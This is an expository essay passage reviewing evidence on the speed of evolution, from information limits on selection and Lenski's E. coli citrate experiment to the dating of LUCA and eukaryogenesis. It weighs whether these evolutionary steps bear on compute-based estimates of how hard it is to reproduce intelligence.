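The usual unit for the speed of evolution is the darwin. A trait evolves at one darwin if its size changes by a factor of e (about 2.718) in a million years. To find the rate, a biologist takes the natural logarithm of the trait's average size at two dates, subtracts the earlier from the later and divides by the time between them in millions of years:

rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt.

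If a bird's beak grows 10% longer in a century, the natural logarithm of its length rises by about 0.095 in 0.0001 million years, a rate of about 950 darwins. Another unit, the haldane, counts change in standard deviations per generation. The standard deviation measures how much individuals normally differ from one another. Haldanes suit comparisons between animals that breed at different speeds, and *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* uses them for fossil human ancestors. But publications often leave out the data needed to calculate haldanes, according to *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals*, so many comparisons use darwins.

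The 503 biological rates in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* range from 0.003 to about 298,000 darwins, with an average near 3,200. No trait could sustain that average rate for long, because a trait growing that fast would reach nearly 10^14 times its original size in ten thousand years.

Measured rates of evolution are highest over the shortest intervals. The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich showed this in 1983, and Luke Harmon and colleagues reported in 2021 that rates of DNA change and species formation follow the same pattern. Josef Uyeda and colleagues (2011) combined body sizes from living and fossil mammals, birds, lizards and snakes. They found that size often changes quickly within a million years, but that these changes do not accumulate. Lineages diverge increasingly only over longer periods, which Uyeda and colleagues explained by rare bursts of change. On this view, short-term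 evolution keeps reversing. For example, a beak that grows in wet decades and shrinks in dry ones evolves quickly within each decade but hardly changes over a century.

### Real change or measurement error

*Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales* (O'Meara and Beaulieu, 2024) argues that most of this pattern is a statistical artefact. Every measurement contains some error, which does not depend on the time between samples. Suppose two samples of a species differ by 2% in average size only because the researchers caught different animals. The calculated rate is 2,000 darwins if the samples are ten years apart and 0.002 darwins if they are ten million years apart. Calculated rates would therefore fall as the interval lengthens even if nothing had evolved.

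To test this, they took 5,886 observations from Uyeda's collection, split each rate into an amount of change and a length of time, and shuffled the amounts at random. A change that took decades could be paired with an interval of millions of years. They then fitted a curve with three parts: a term that shrinks as 1/t, a constant, and a steady trend. The curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in the rates, and curves fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6% on average. As a control, they simulated family trees that branched at a constant rate and contained no errors, and the pattern did not appear.

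The shuffling test shows that how much a species changed has little to do with how long it had to change, except over the longest intervals. Either measurement error or real changes that keep reversing could produce this result, and the test can't distinguish between them. O'Meara and Beaulieu acknowledge that natural variation may account for some of the scatter in the data. *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* treats the same finding as a fact about evolution, and calls conventional rates meaningless for change within species. Either way, we can't extrapolate a rate measured over decades to millions of years, or conclude from a low long-term rate that selection is weak.

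### How many bits a generation can add

Another approach is to calculate how much information selection could add to a population each generation. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Suppose an adaptation depends on n such choices. By chance, one individual in 2^n will have them all right. If a population doubles every generation and selection removes the less fit half, the share of well-adapted individuals can at most double, so they need about n generations to take over. Selection has added n bits in n generations. The geneticist Motoo Kimura arrived at this limit of one bit per generation in 1961.

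In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a similar limit that he derived in 1995 for species that reproduce sexually. If each pair has N offspring, selection can add at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for pairs with four offspring and three bits for pairs with sixteen. The limit applies to all of an animal's traits combined, so only part of it is available for improving the brain.

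The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the less fit half dies. The population gains about one bit per generation without sex, in line with Kimura, and on the order of √G bits with sex. In a random population, the number of good bits has a standard deviation of √G/2, and removing the lower half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations. Sex then mixes the survivors' bits in their children, which restores most of the spread, so the next generation can gain nearly as much. A genome of 10^8 bits would gain several thousand bits per generation.

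Worden objects that the effects of genes on fitness do not add up in this way. A protein works only if it folds properly, which depends on many parts of its sequence at once, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing. This is a good reason to doubt that MacKay's rate applies to the invention of a new protein or organ, but the objection is weaker when selection adjusts parts that already work. If fitness is a product of many terms, as Worden suggests, its logarithm is a sum. Shuffling genes should then help in much the same way, as long as each term can improve a little by itself.

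Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit that helps explain the disagreement. They define information by comparing evolution with and without selection. If selection makes n letters of DNA come out the same every time, where they would otherwise be random, it has added 2n bits, because each letter has four possibilities. The information a population can gain in one generation is at most

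k × N × C,

where N is the size of the population, k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for species where selection acts on both parents, and C measures how much fitness varies between individuals. The earlier limits were roughly C, without the factor of N.

The extra factor comes from weak selection. If only the carriers of a good variant can breed, the variant spreads to the whole population in a single generation, but nearly all of that selection goes into making it spread quickly. If carriers have only a slight advantage, variants spread mostly by chance, and selection only shifts the odds of which one spreads to everyone. This requires far less variation in fitness for each bit of information gained. Weak selection works well for traits that depend on many genes with small effects, and genetic surveys suggest that such traits are common.

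#### Since the split from chimpanzees

Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. If a generation lasts 25 years, that is 240,000 generations. The table shows how much information selection could have added in that time under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Bits per generation | Total since the split |
|---|---|---|
| One bit for the whole body | 1 | 240,000 bits (30 kilobytes) |
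| A tenth of a bit for the brain | 0.1 | 24,000 bits (3 kilobytes) |
| Weak selection on many genes | 600 | 144 million bits (18 megabytes) |

The second row uses an illustrative figure from Worden, and the third uses an example from Hledík and colleagues, with a population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03. At that rate, selection could specify 10% of the human genome in about a million generations. They doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably undid earlier adaptation.

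Nobody knows how many bits separate a human brain from a chimpanzee's, so we can't say whether the strictest limit would have constrained our ancestors' evolution. Worden thinks the number is small. He estimates that animals have gone through 100 million generations since brains appeared, which allows about 10 million bits of brain design. The rapid growth of the human brain took less than 1% of that time, so he concludes that at most a few percent of its design is new. But this compares one upper limit with another. If earlier animals gained far fewer bits than the limit allowed, the recent changes could be a much larger share of the total.

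### Waiting for the right mutation

These limits describe how fast selection can spread useful variants, but selection can't favour a variant until some individual carries it. In a population of 10,000, an innovation that needs 24 bits to be right at once should turn up by chance about every 1,700 generations, and one that needs 40 bits about every 110 million generations.

Worden calculates how much faster an innovation evolves when partial progress helps. In his example, a 40-bit innovation evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. About one individual in sixteen has any given stage by chance, and selection takes roughly 130 generations to spread it to half the population. The whole innovation then takes about 1,300 generations.

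In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues worked out how the time needed to evolve a new function depends on L, the number of DNA letters in the sequence that has to change. An average bacterial gene has about 1,000 letters and an average human gene about 3,000. In their basic model, a population moves at random from sequence to sequence, one mutation at a time, until it comes close enough to a target sequence to perform the new function. Until then, no mutation improves fitness, so selection doesn't guide the search.

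A random sequence matches the target at about a quarter of its positions, because DNA has four letters. A population that is closer than this tends to drift away, because mutations break more matches than they create. If sequences that differ from the target at three-quarters of their positions are good enough, the population finds one fairly quickly. If only closer sequences are good enough, the expected wait grows exponentially with L, even when the search starts only a few mutations away.

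Searching with many populations at once does not solve the problem, because the number of populations would have to grow exponentially too. Sexual recombination shortens the wait by a factor of at most about L, which makes little difference when the wait is exponential. Chatterjee and colleagues also found exponential waits in some models where fitness rises towards the target, and in some with a great many targets scattered at random.

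Evolution can find a useful new gene by repeatedly restarting the search close to one. Cells sometimes copy a gene by accident, leaving a spare that can change while the original keeps working. If the spare is only a few mutations from something useful, and new spares keep appearing, most will drift away from it but a few will happen to mutate toward it.

If a spare is k mutations from the target in a gene of L letters, the chance that its next k mutations are exactly the right ones is k!/(3L)^k, because each mutation has to hit one of the remaining wrong positions and change it to the right letter out of three. For a gene of 1,000 letters, this is about one in 4.5 million when k is 2 and one in 4.5 billion when k is 3. Those odds are far better than a blind search's, since there are about 10^602 possible sequences of that length. For a given k, the number of tries needed also grows only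 in proportion to L^k, so the target can still be found in longer genes.

Such calculations of how long evolution takes depend heavily on the model. In *Simple stochastic birth and death models of genome evolution*, Karev, Wolf and Koonin found that the simplest model of gene duplication and loss would take unrealistically long to build the large families of related genes found in real genomes. A model that allowed for interactions within a family was much faster. Some functions may also be so common among random sequences that a blind search finds them. Chatterjee and colleagues mention an experiment in which biochemists isolated a new RNA enzyme from a pool of random sequences, but doubt that this could work for long sequences. Chatterjee and colleagues' own result is most useful for explaining why evolution so often modifies old genes. It also implies that an innovation can depend on whether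 a suitable precursor happens to exist.

### The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

An experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski started in 1988 has shown both fast improvement and a very long wait. Lenski founded twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* and has kept them growing on a small daily ration of glucose. The populations have passed 82,500 generations, according to the website of the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE). Within the first 5,000, all twelve were growing 50% faster than their ancestor, as the science writer Carl Zimmer (2013) reported, and their improvement then slowed.

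The liquid they grow in also contains citrate, at about twelve times the concentration of the glucose, but *E. coli* normally cannot use citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to do so, and it soon grew several times larger. None of the other eleven had evolved this ability after 70,000 generations, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*.

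Someone who knew only about the successful population would think that this innovation takes about 31,500 generations. Across all twelve populations, there was one success in roughly 800,000 generations. We can't estimate the typical wait precisely from a single success, but it was probably much longer than 31,500 generations. We have the same problem with the Earth, because we see the successful planet and none of the failures.

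Zachary Blount tested why the wait was so long. Lenski's group freezes samples of every population, so Blount could thaw bacteria from different dates and let them evolve again. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes these replays, which he and colleagues first published in 2008. If using citrate required only one extremely rare mutation, bacteria from any date should have been equally likely to acquire it. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often, though still rarely, evidently because earlier mutations had raised the chance of success.

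Genome sequencing showed how the bacteria gained this ability. They already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene was switched off when oxygen was present. A cell accidentally duplicated a stretch of DNA, which put a copy of the gene next to a switch that stays on in oxygen. Further copies then strengthened the ability, which was weak at first. This resembles the process Chatterjee and colleagues proposed, since the bacteria reused an existing gene that was one duplication away from being useful.

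Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that history mattered in a different way than the replays had suggested. They inserted the switched-on gene into the ancestor and into 23 strains from different dates. It raised the ancestor's fitness by about 1%, close to the smallest effect they could detect, compared with about 2% in the strain where the ability evolved. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 strains, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20%. The first step towards using citrate had therefore probably been slightly useful from the beginning, but bacteria with bigger improvements on glucose outcompeted any that took it. The step could succeed only in a lineage that had avoided the mutations that made it harmful, and only once the competition had slowed down.

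The Scientist's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* covered a study in the *Journal of Bacteriology* that disputed the original explanation of the delay. In the study, *E. coli* grown in conditions that strongly favoured citrate use evolved the ability within about a hundred generations. So the innovation was slow to evolve because the original environment rewarded something else, not because it was intrinsically slow, which fits the finding about competition. A forecaster who knew how long the innovation took but not the environment could easily have mistaken the delay for a measure of difficulty.

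### Two jumps in body size

The fossil record also contains long waits and bursts. Payne, Boyer and colleagues (2009), in *Two-phase increase in the maximum size of life over 3.5 billion years*, collected the sizes of the largest known fossils from each period. The volume of the largest organism rose by about 16 orders of magnitude, and about three-quarters of that rise happened in two jumps that together lasted about a fifth of the history of life. The first jump, about 1.9 Ga, coincided with the first visible fossils that may be eukaryotes. The second, from 600 to 450 Ma, coincided with the appearance of large animals. Since then, the largest animals have grown by only about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

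Maximum size stayed roughly constant for about a billion years between the jumps, whereas random changes in size from a small starting point should have made it rise quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The first jump is less certain than the second, partly because it depends on *Grypania*, a fossil that some researchers interpret as a tangle of microbial filaments. Leaving it out would move the jump to as late as 1.6 billion years ago without making it much smaller. Rocks of that age also preserve few fossils, so the rise may have been more gradual than it looks.

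Even the second jump was extremely slow by the standards of living populations. Volume rose by nearly six orders of magnitude over 150 million years. That is about a hundredfold increase in length, or a rate of 0.03 darwins. A lineage that kept evolving at one darwin would have grown that much in less than 5 million years. Selection for larger bodies could have worked far faster, so something else must have limited the pace.

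Payne and colleagues suggest that oxygen was the limit, since both jumps came at about the same time as rises in atmospheric oxygen or soon after. The oldest definite fossil of a multicellular eukaryote, a red alga from about 1.2 Ga, is some 600 million years older than the first large animals, so multicellular life existed long before it became large. *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans* describes oxygen as permitting change rather than as a single trigger, and adds that life responded to it after delays. Such delays are not unusual. *Approaches to Macroevolution* gives warm-bloodedness as another innovation that appeared long before the groups that had it became dominant.

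### Fast selection and slow innovation

Selection can be fast while innovation is slow, because selection can improve a working design quickly and then run out of improvements. *Simulating short- and long-term evolutionary dynamics on rugged landscapes* (2021) uses a computer model to show how this could produce bursts of improvement. The model's digital genomes soon ran out of helpful changes to individual digits and then stopped improving for a long time. Eventually a rare mutation raised fitness by reversing a whole stretch of the genome, and a rapid series of small improvements followed.

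Bursts of rapid change do not require a different kind of evolution. Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2022), in *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*, found that even abrupt shifts in mammals can be explained statistically as many small steps biased in one direction. They also found that lineages gained the ability to explore new forms far more often than they lost it.

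The long gaps in the history of life therefore probably reflect waits for the right conditions or mutations more than slow selection, and the cause of a wait affects how much luck was involved. If the second jump in size depended on oxygen, another planet whose air changed in the same way might follow a similar timetable. But if an innovation required an improbable mutation in a lineage that happened to have the right genes, it might take far longer on most planets than it did on Earth, or never happen.

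## The first cells and the eukaryotic cell

Researchers who count hard steps nearly always include two changes that happened long before any animal had a nerve cell. Chemistry produced the first cells, and much later some of their descendants became eukaryotic cells, the larger, internally divided cells that make up every animal, plant and fungus. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP covers neither change, because her count starts with the first nervous systems. How much luck they took therefore affects her ceiling only if AI developers would have to repeat them, or if it is evidence of how much luck the later stages took.

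### How old life is

Ancient crystals called zircons suggest that the Earth had oceans by about 4.4 Ga. Few rocks survive from the next billion years, and the evidence for life in them gets weaker with age. Most researchers accept fossils from 3.5 Ga. Stromatolites, layered mounds built by mats of microbes, may go back to 3.7 Ga in Greenland.

The older evidence is chemical. Living things take up carbon-12 slightly more readily than the heavier carbon-13, so carbon with unusually little carbon-13 may have come from something alive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list such carbon from 3.86 Ga and, inside a single zircon, from 4.1 Ga. But Westall (2025) warns in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* that processes that don't involve life can produce similar signals. She adds that no record remains of the environment in which life began.

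The oldest date comes from genes. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) used a molecular clock to date this ancestor, known as LUCA, from which all living bacteria, archaea (a second group of simple microbes) and eukaryotes descend. LUCA wasn't the first living thing, and it probably lived among many other organisms whose lines died out.

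LUCA is hard to date because it normally sits at the root of the tree of life, where errors build up and we have no evidence of how fast genes were changing. Moody and colleagues avoided this problem by using five pairs of genes, each of which arose when a single gene was copied before LUCA lived. LUCA had both copies and passed them on, so a family tree of the pair has the copying event at its root and contains LUCA twice. Every later split between species also appears twice. Both appearances must have the same date, so one fossil can calibrate the molecular clock in two places.

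Moody and colleagues set the upper limit on LUCA's age at 4.51 Ga, when the impact that formed the Moon would have sterilised the planet. The lower limit was 2.95 Ga, the age of rocks with chemical signs of oxygen-producing photosynthesis. They did not assume, as some earlier studies had, that nothing could have survived an asteroid bombardment around 3.8 Ga, because the evidence for that bombardment has weakened. Two models of how the rate of genetic change varies gave ages of 4.18–4.33 Ga and 4.09–4.32 Ga. The combined estimate is wider, at 3.94–4.52 Ga.

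The agreement between the two models gives limited reassurance, because the limits on LUCA's age are more than 1.5 billion years apart and there are no undisputed fossils from the first part of that interval to show whether genes changed at the assumed rates.

Moody and colleagues also estimated what LUCA was like by comparing the genes of 700 living microbes. For each family of genes, they calculated the probability that LUCA had it, allowing for the genes that microbes often pick up from one another. Only 399 families passed their strictest test, but adding up the probabilities for all families gives about 1,300. Living microbes with that many families have about 2,600 proteins and 2.75 million letters of DNA, so LUCA was probably about as complex as many modern bacteria. It lived without oxygen and seems to have had a simple immune system against viruses.

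Earlier estimates of LUCA's gene content ranged from 80 to 1,529 gene families. Delaye (2024), in *The Unfinished Reconstructed Nature of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, notes that different methods identify sets of ancient proteins that only partly overlap. The list of LUCA's genes is therefore much less certain than the conclusion that LUCA was already a capable cell.

If both the date and the size are right, evolution produced a cell of this kind within about 200 million years of the first oceans. That is surprisingly quick, but not too quick for natural selection. A genome of 2.75 million letters holds at most 5.5 million bits, so even at one bit per generation and one generation per year, selection could have specified all of it in 5.5 million years. This calculation assumes that something could already copy itself, and we can't infer from the dates how unlikely that first step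 was.

### Does an early start mean an easy start?

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, concluded that life's early start is some evidence that life is common, but is also consistent with an arbitrarily low chance of life starting. Their answer depended mostly on the prior. We should expect an early start if life starts easily, but observers might find one even if life hardly ever begins, because a planet where it began late would not have had time to produce them.

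The astronomer David Kipping tried to avoid choosing a prior for the rate. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, compared two hypotheses about abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter. Under the fast hypothesis, life on a planet like ours almost always starts well before the date of our earliest evidence for it. Under the slow one, it usually takes far longer. He then calculated how much better the fast hypothesis predicts what we see, in the case least favourable to it, where intelligence is itself a hard step. The odds are at least

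T / (2t),

where T is the total time for which the Earth can support life, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life. (The formula changes slightly if t is large.)

With LUCA at 4.2 Ga, t is about 0.2 billion years and the odds are 13 to 1 in favour of fast life. These odds combine evidence from when life started and when people appeared. If life and intelligence are both hard steps, life was equally likely to start at any point in the 4.4 billion years before people appeared. The chance that it started in the first 0.2 billion is about 4.6%, which favours fast life by 22 to 1. But people should appear later, on average, with two hard steps than with one. They did appear late, which favours slow life by about 1.7 to 1. Dividing 22 by 1.7 gives 13.

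The odds depend heavily on which evidence we accept. Kipping calculated three of the rows below, and the other two come from applying his formula to different dates.

| Earliest evidence accepted | Date | Minimum odds for fast life |
|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted fossils | 3.5 Ga | 2.9 to 1 |
| Greenland stromatolites | 3.7 Ga | 3.8 to 1 |
| LUCA, at the young end of the wider range | 3.94 Ga | 5.7 to 1 |
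| Carbon in a zircon | 4.1 Ga | 8.7 to 1 |
| LUCA, central estimate | 4.2 Ga | 13 to 1 |

Statisticians often call odds above 10 to 1 "strong evidence", and only the LUCA date gives odds that high. With that date, the odds never fell below 10 to 1, even when Kipping varied how long the Earth will remain habitable or supposed that an unknown civilisation had appeared 535 million years ago. He acknowledged that the LUCA date is new and may turn out to be wrong. He also noted that life could start quickly on planets like the Earth and still be rare, if such planets are rare.

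Kipping's result does not refute Spiegel and Turner, because odds of 13 to 1 have to be combined with prior beliefs. Someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give fast life a probability of about 93%. Someone who thought slow life a hundred times as likely as fast life, perhaps because the simplest self-copying molecule looks very hard to make by chance, should still think it about eight times as likely.

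The slow hypothesis also covers a very wide range of average waiting times, and we can't use the dates to choose among them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that life would have had to appear within about 5 million years for us to rule out extreme rarity. Even the LUCA date allows for a wait forty times that long.

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It shows that the competing formulas in this debate are compatible and differ only in which facts they treat as known. By the simplest formula, if life began 500 million years after the Earth formed, that date is only about 3.3 times as likely under the best-fitting rate as under an arbitrarily slow one.

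Kipping's calculation also assumes that life could have started at any time. If life needed conditions that disappeared after the first 500 million years, it would have to have started within those years, even if its origin was very improbable. The 4.2 Ga date would then favour a fast origin over a slow one by little more than 2 to 1. We can't rule out that the conditions disappeared, since we don't know what the first environment was like.

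The dates favour an easy origin of life but don't rule out an extremely improbable one. Finding a second, independent origin would be much stronger evidence, as Spiegel and Turner also concluded. The question hardly matters to an engineer, because the origin of life is the problem of getting matter to store and copy information, which computers already do.

### A merger of two cells

Bacteria and archaea, together called prokaryotes, usually have small cells with few internal compartments. A eukaryotic cell keeps its DNA in a nucleus. It also has a system of internal membranes, a skeleton of protein filaments, and mitochondria, the compartments that supply most of its energy.

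Mitochondria descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell. Their closest relatives are the alphaproteobacteria, and the other cell was very probably one of the Asgard archaea, a group discovered about a decade ago. *Asgard archaea* (Schleper and Rodrigues-Oliveira, 2026) reviews the evidence for this, including the discovery in these archaea of many proteins previously known only from eukaryotes.

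*Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* (Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traced the origins of genes shared by eukaryotes. For each of about 4,300 groups of related genes, the study compared family trees to find the most likely prokaryotic relative. Asgard archaea received half of the total statistical weight and contributed most of the machinery for copying DNA and making proteins. The clear contributions from alphaproteobacteria were mostly limited to energy production and the assembly of iron–sulphur clusters, which many enzymes need.

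Eukaryotic membranes are harder to explain, because archaea and bacteria build theirs from different kinds of lipid and eukaryotes use the bacterial kind. An archaeal host must therefore have replaced its membrane. Some biologists propose instead that a bacterium first engulfed an archaeon, which lost its membrane and became the nucleus. In this account, a second merger later added the mitochondrion.

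The number of partners is still in dispute. Bernabeu, Manzano-Morales and colleagues (2026) examined contributions from other microbes and from viruses in *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis*. The biologist Arnau Sebé Pedrós told the Science Media Centre in Spain that the study gives a larger role to genes acquired from bacteria and giant viruses than other recent studies do. Another commentator, Iñaki Ruiz-Trillo, considered it a significant contribution but urged caution about some of its more ambitious conclusions.

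### When the parts came together

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues dated eukaryotes to between 1.9 and 1.6 Ga, partly from two molecular clock studies. Those studies estimate when the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes lived. That ancestor already had a nucleus and mitochondria, so these features had evolved by then, but the estimates don't show when they began to evolve.

Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) dated the earlier stages too, in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*. Many parts of the eukaryotic cell depend on genes that evolved when an older gene was copied and the two copies took on different jobs. They found 135 gene families in which this happened before the last common ancestor of eukaryotes, 95 from archaea and 40 from bacteria. They first built a dated tree of life, then used its dates to calibrate the tree of each family.

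| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Host lineage separates from its closest known archaeal relatives | 3.05–2.79 Ga |
| Genes for the cell skeleton, internal membranes and nucleus multiply | about 3.0–2.25 Ga |
| Ancestors of mitochondria separate from their closest known bacterial relatives | 2.37–2.13 Ga |
| The bacterium is living inside the host | by about 2.2 Ga |
| Last common ancestor of living eukaryotes | 1.80–1.67 Ga |

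The last row agrees with the earlier dates of 1.9 to 1.6 Ga. It also fits the oldest widely accepted eukaryotic fossils, from Australia (about 1.78 Ga) and China (about 1.64 Ga), and *Qingshania*, a multicellular fossil from about 1.63 Ga that probably belongs to the group containing plants and algae. But other clock studies have put the last common ancestor anywhere from 2.39 to 0.95 Ga.

Kay and colleagues' most important finding was that about 85% of the duplications in archaeal genes came before the host took in the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. The host therefore seems to have been building an internal skeleton and compartments by itself for hundreds of millions of years. Sebé Pedrós said that the studies by Tobiasson, Bernabeu and their colleagues also support a late arrival for the mitochondrion.

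The order is not settled, for two reasons. First, a duplication gives only the maximum age of a new function, because the copies may have kept the old function for a long time. Second, the method converts genetic change into time, and genes may have changed unusually fast during the merger, which would distort the dates.

Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, argues for the second point. The bacterium had evolved to live with oxygen, but the host had not. Once the bacterium was inside, its use of oxygen would have released reactive compounds that damage DNA. Even by low estimates, about one in every 500 oxygen molecules ends up this way. The host would have mutated quickly, and selection would have favoured extra genes for repair. In a molecular clock analysis, this short burst of change could look like a long period of slow change, so the host's duplications would be dated much too early.

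Speijer notes that several of the early duplications do involve DNA repair. He also asks what happened to the complex hosts that never took in a bacterium. Every known eukaryote has mitochondria or descends from ancestors that had them, and the Asgard archaea that biologists have grown have no internal compartments. He concedes that most researchers in the field think the complex host came first. Finding an archaeon that has a nucleus and can engulf other cells would show that they are right.

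Kay and colleagues repeated their analysis with different trees and fossil dates and found the same order. Their clock allows rates to vary between branches, but they accept that real variation was probably more complicated than any current method can capture.

### Did complex cells need mitochondria?

The order of events matters because Nick Lane and William Martin argued in *The energetics of genome complexity* (2010) that no cell could get enough energy to become complex without mitochondria.

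Cells that respire make their main fuel, ATP, by pumping protons across a membrane. Bacteria use their plasma membrane, which encloses the cell, for this. A bacterium ten times as long in every direction would have a hundred times the surface and a thousand times the volume, leaving a tenth as much membrane per unit of volume. Very large bacteria also need energy for thousands of copies of their whole genome, spread out near the membrane to control respiration. Mitochondria removed both limits by putting the energy-producing membrane inside the cell and keeping only a tiny genome each. Lane and Martin calculated that this allowed a 200,000-fold increase in the number of genes a cell could express. If they are right, complex cells could evolve only after one prokaryote came to live inside another, which hardly ever happens.

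The evolutionary biologists Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov replied in several papers, including *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2017). They thought energy per gene was the wrong measure, because selection acts on the share of a cell's whole energy budget that an extra gene uses. That budget rises almost in proportion to the cell's volume, with no jump between prokaryotes and eukaryotes, so an extra gene is a smaller burden in a large cell whether or not it has mitochondria. They also pointed out that internal membranes take a lot of energy to build and that eukaryotes don't turn energy into growth more efficiently than bacteria do.

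A later analysis supports part of each position. Paul Schavemaker and Sergio Muñoz-Gómez, in *The role of mitochondrial energetics in the origin and diversification of eukaryotes* (2022), calculated that a prokaryote would run short of membrane only if it divided quickly or was larger than the first eukaryotes probably were. They concluded that the first eukaryotes could have managed without mitochondria, but that the later diversification of eukaryotes depended on mitochondria.

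Kay and colleagues' dates fit this view. A host that was already building compartments 2.5 billion years ago did not need mitochondria to start becoming complex. But Kay and colleagues don't claim that the host was as large or elaborate as a modern eukaryote, so mitochondria could still have been essential for what came later.

### A limit on longer proteins

Another proposal, from Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues in *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (2025), is that the origin of eukaryotes ended a search that had become too hard. They measured the lengths of nearly 150 million genes from 33,627 genomes and 55 million proteins from 9,913 species.

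A protein is a chain of amino acids, and three letters of DNA specify each amino acid. In bacteria and archaea, nearly all of a gene codes for protein, so the average protein has about a third as many amino acids as the average gene has letters. This ratio holds until genes average about 1,500 letters. In species with longer genes, proteins still average about 500 amino acids, and the extra DNA does not code for protein. Human genes average about 68,000 letters. Some of the extra DNA helps control genes and lets a cell make several proteins from one gene.

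The rest is inference. Muro and colleagues suggested that gene lengths have grown by random multiplication since LUCA, so that the average rises exponentially. They proposed that longer proteins were useful until there were too many possible sequences for evolution to search, and that eukaryotes then escaped this limit by adding DNA that does not code for protein. They compared this to computing problems that are easy when small, hardest at a critical size, and easier again beyond it. They measured difficulty as the time since LUCA divided by average gene length, a ratio that peaks when the average gene is about 1,500 letters long.

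For any quantity that grows exponentially from a starting size L₀, elapsed time divided by size is greatest when the size reaches e × L₀, so the peak does not show that evolution was searching for anything. Muro and colleagues estimated L₀ as 554 letters, which puts the peak at about 1,500 letters whatever caused the growth. The match with the length at which proteins stop growing is interesting, though L₀ was itself estimated from living species.

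They also dated the transition to 2.6 Ga, about a billion years after LUCA, which they placed at 3.6 Ga. If LUCA lived at 4.2 Ga, the transition moves back to roughly 3.0 to 3.2 Ga, when the host lineage had barely separated from other archaea, if at all. The match is weak evidence in any case, because Kay's dates for the whole process span more than a billion years.

Proteins could also have stopped growing for other reasons. Long ones take more energy and material to make and can be slow to fold. The limit also applies only to averages. Zebrafish proteins average 538 amino acids with a standard deviation of 562, so many are far longer. And evolution can avoid most of the search for a long protein by copying an existing gene, as Chatterjee and colleagues showed. Muro and colleagues themselves explain the growth of genes partly by gene copying.

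Other work supports the measurement more than the explanation. *Protein length distribution is remarkably uniform across the tree of life* (Nevers, Glover and colleagues, 2023) had already found median protein lengths of 270 amino acids in bacteria, 242 in archaea and 353 in eukaryotes, which vary far less than gene lengths do. *Beyond gene length* (2026) accepts that protein length levels off early and looks at exons, the separate coding pieces of a gene. Across 2,683 genomes, the number of exons per gene keeps rising after proteins stop getting longer, then levels off at about ten. Neither paper tests the explanation that longer proteins were too hard to find.

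### How rare complex cells might be

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave two reasons why the merger might have been extraordinarily improbable. Engulfing a bacterium takes machinery that only eukaryotes are known to have, so it is unclear how the first one got in. Once bacteria were inside, any that burst would have scattered stretches of DNA called introns into the host's genes. Without a nucleus and the machinery for cutting introns out, the host would soon have had few working proteins.

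If Kay and colleagues have the order right, both problems are smaller, because the host already had the beginnings of a nucleus and of the cutting machinery when the bacterium arrived. It probably also had the kind of internal skeleton that cells use to engulf others, although we can't tell from the dates whether it could digest other cells by then. If Speijer is right, the host was simple and the bacterium probably got in by accident, which makes a single lucky event more plausible.

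The long assembly also fits the hard-steps model poorly, because the model treats each step as a sudden event after a random wait. Building a cell through many useful changes over hundreds of millions of years would be more like a fixed delay, which would lower the estimated number of hard steps. Part of the delay may have been due to a lack of oxygen, which started to build up shortly before the bacterium entered the host cell. Still, an early start doesn't rule out that one stage of the assembly was very improbable.

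An engineer would not have to repeat the evolution of the first cells or the eukaryotic cell. Animals could not exist without eukaryotic cells, which include neurons, but Cotra's estimate counts the signals that pass between neurons and leaves out the evolution of the cells themselves. Even the detailed neuron models that Shulman and Bostrom considered simulate how a neuron works, not how its nucleus or mitochondria evolved. The limit on searching for proteins that Muro and colleagues propose, if it exists, applies to chains of amino acids, which computer programs do not use.

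The early transitions could still affect the estimate indirectly, because the hard-steps model limits how many hard steps there were. If there were four, and the last was the arrival of people, the chance that at least one of the other three happened after the first neurons appeared is about 37%. If two of those three were the origin of life and the eukaryotic cell, only one could have happened after the first neurons, and the chance falls to about 14%. Under this model, the more early transitions were hard steps, the less likely it is that the stages an engineer would have to repeat include another one.

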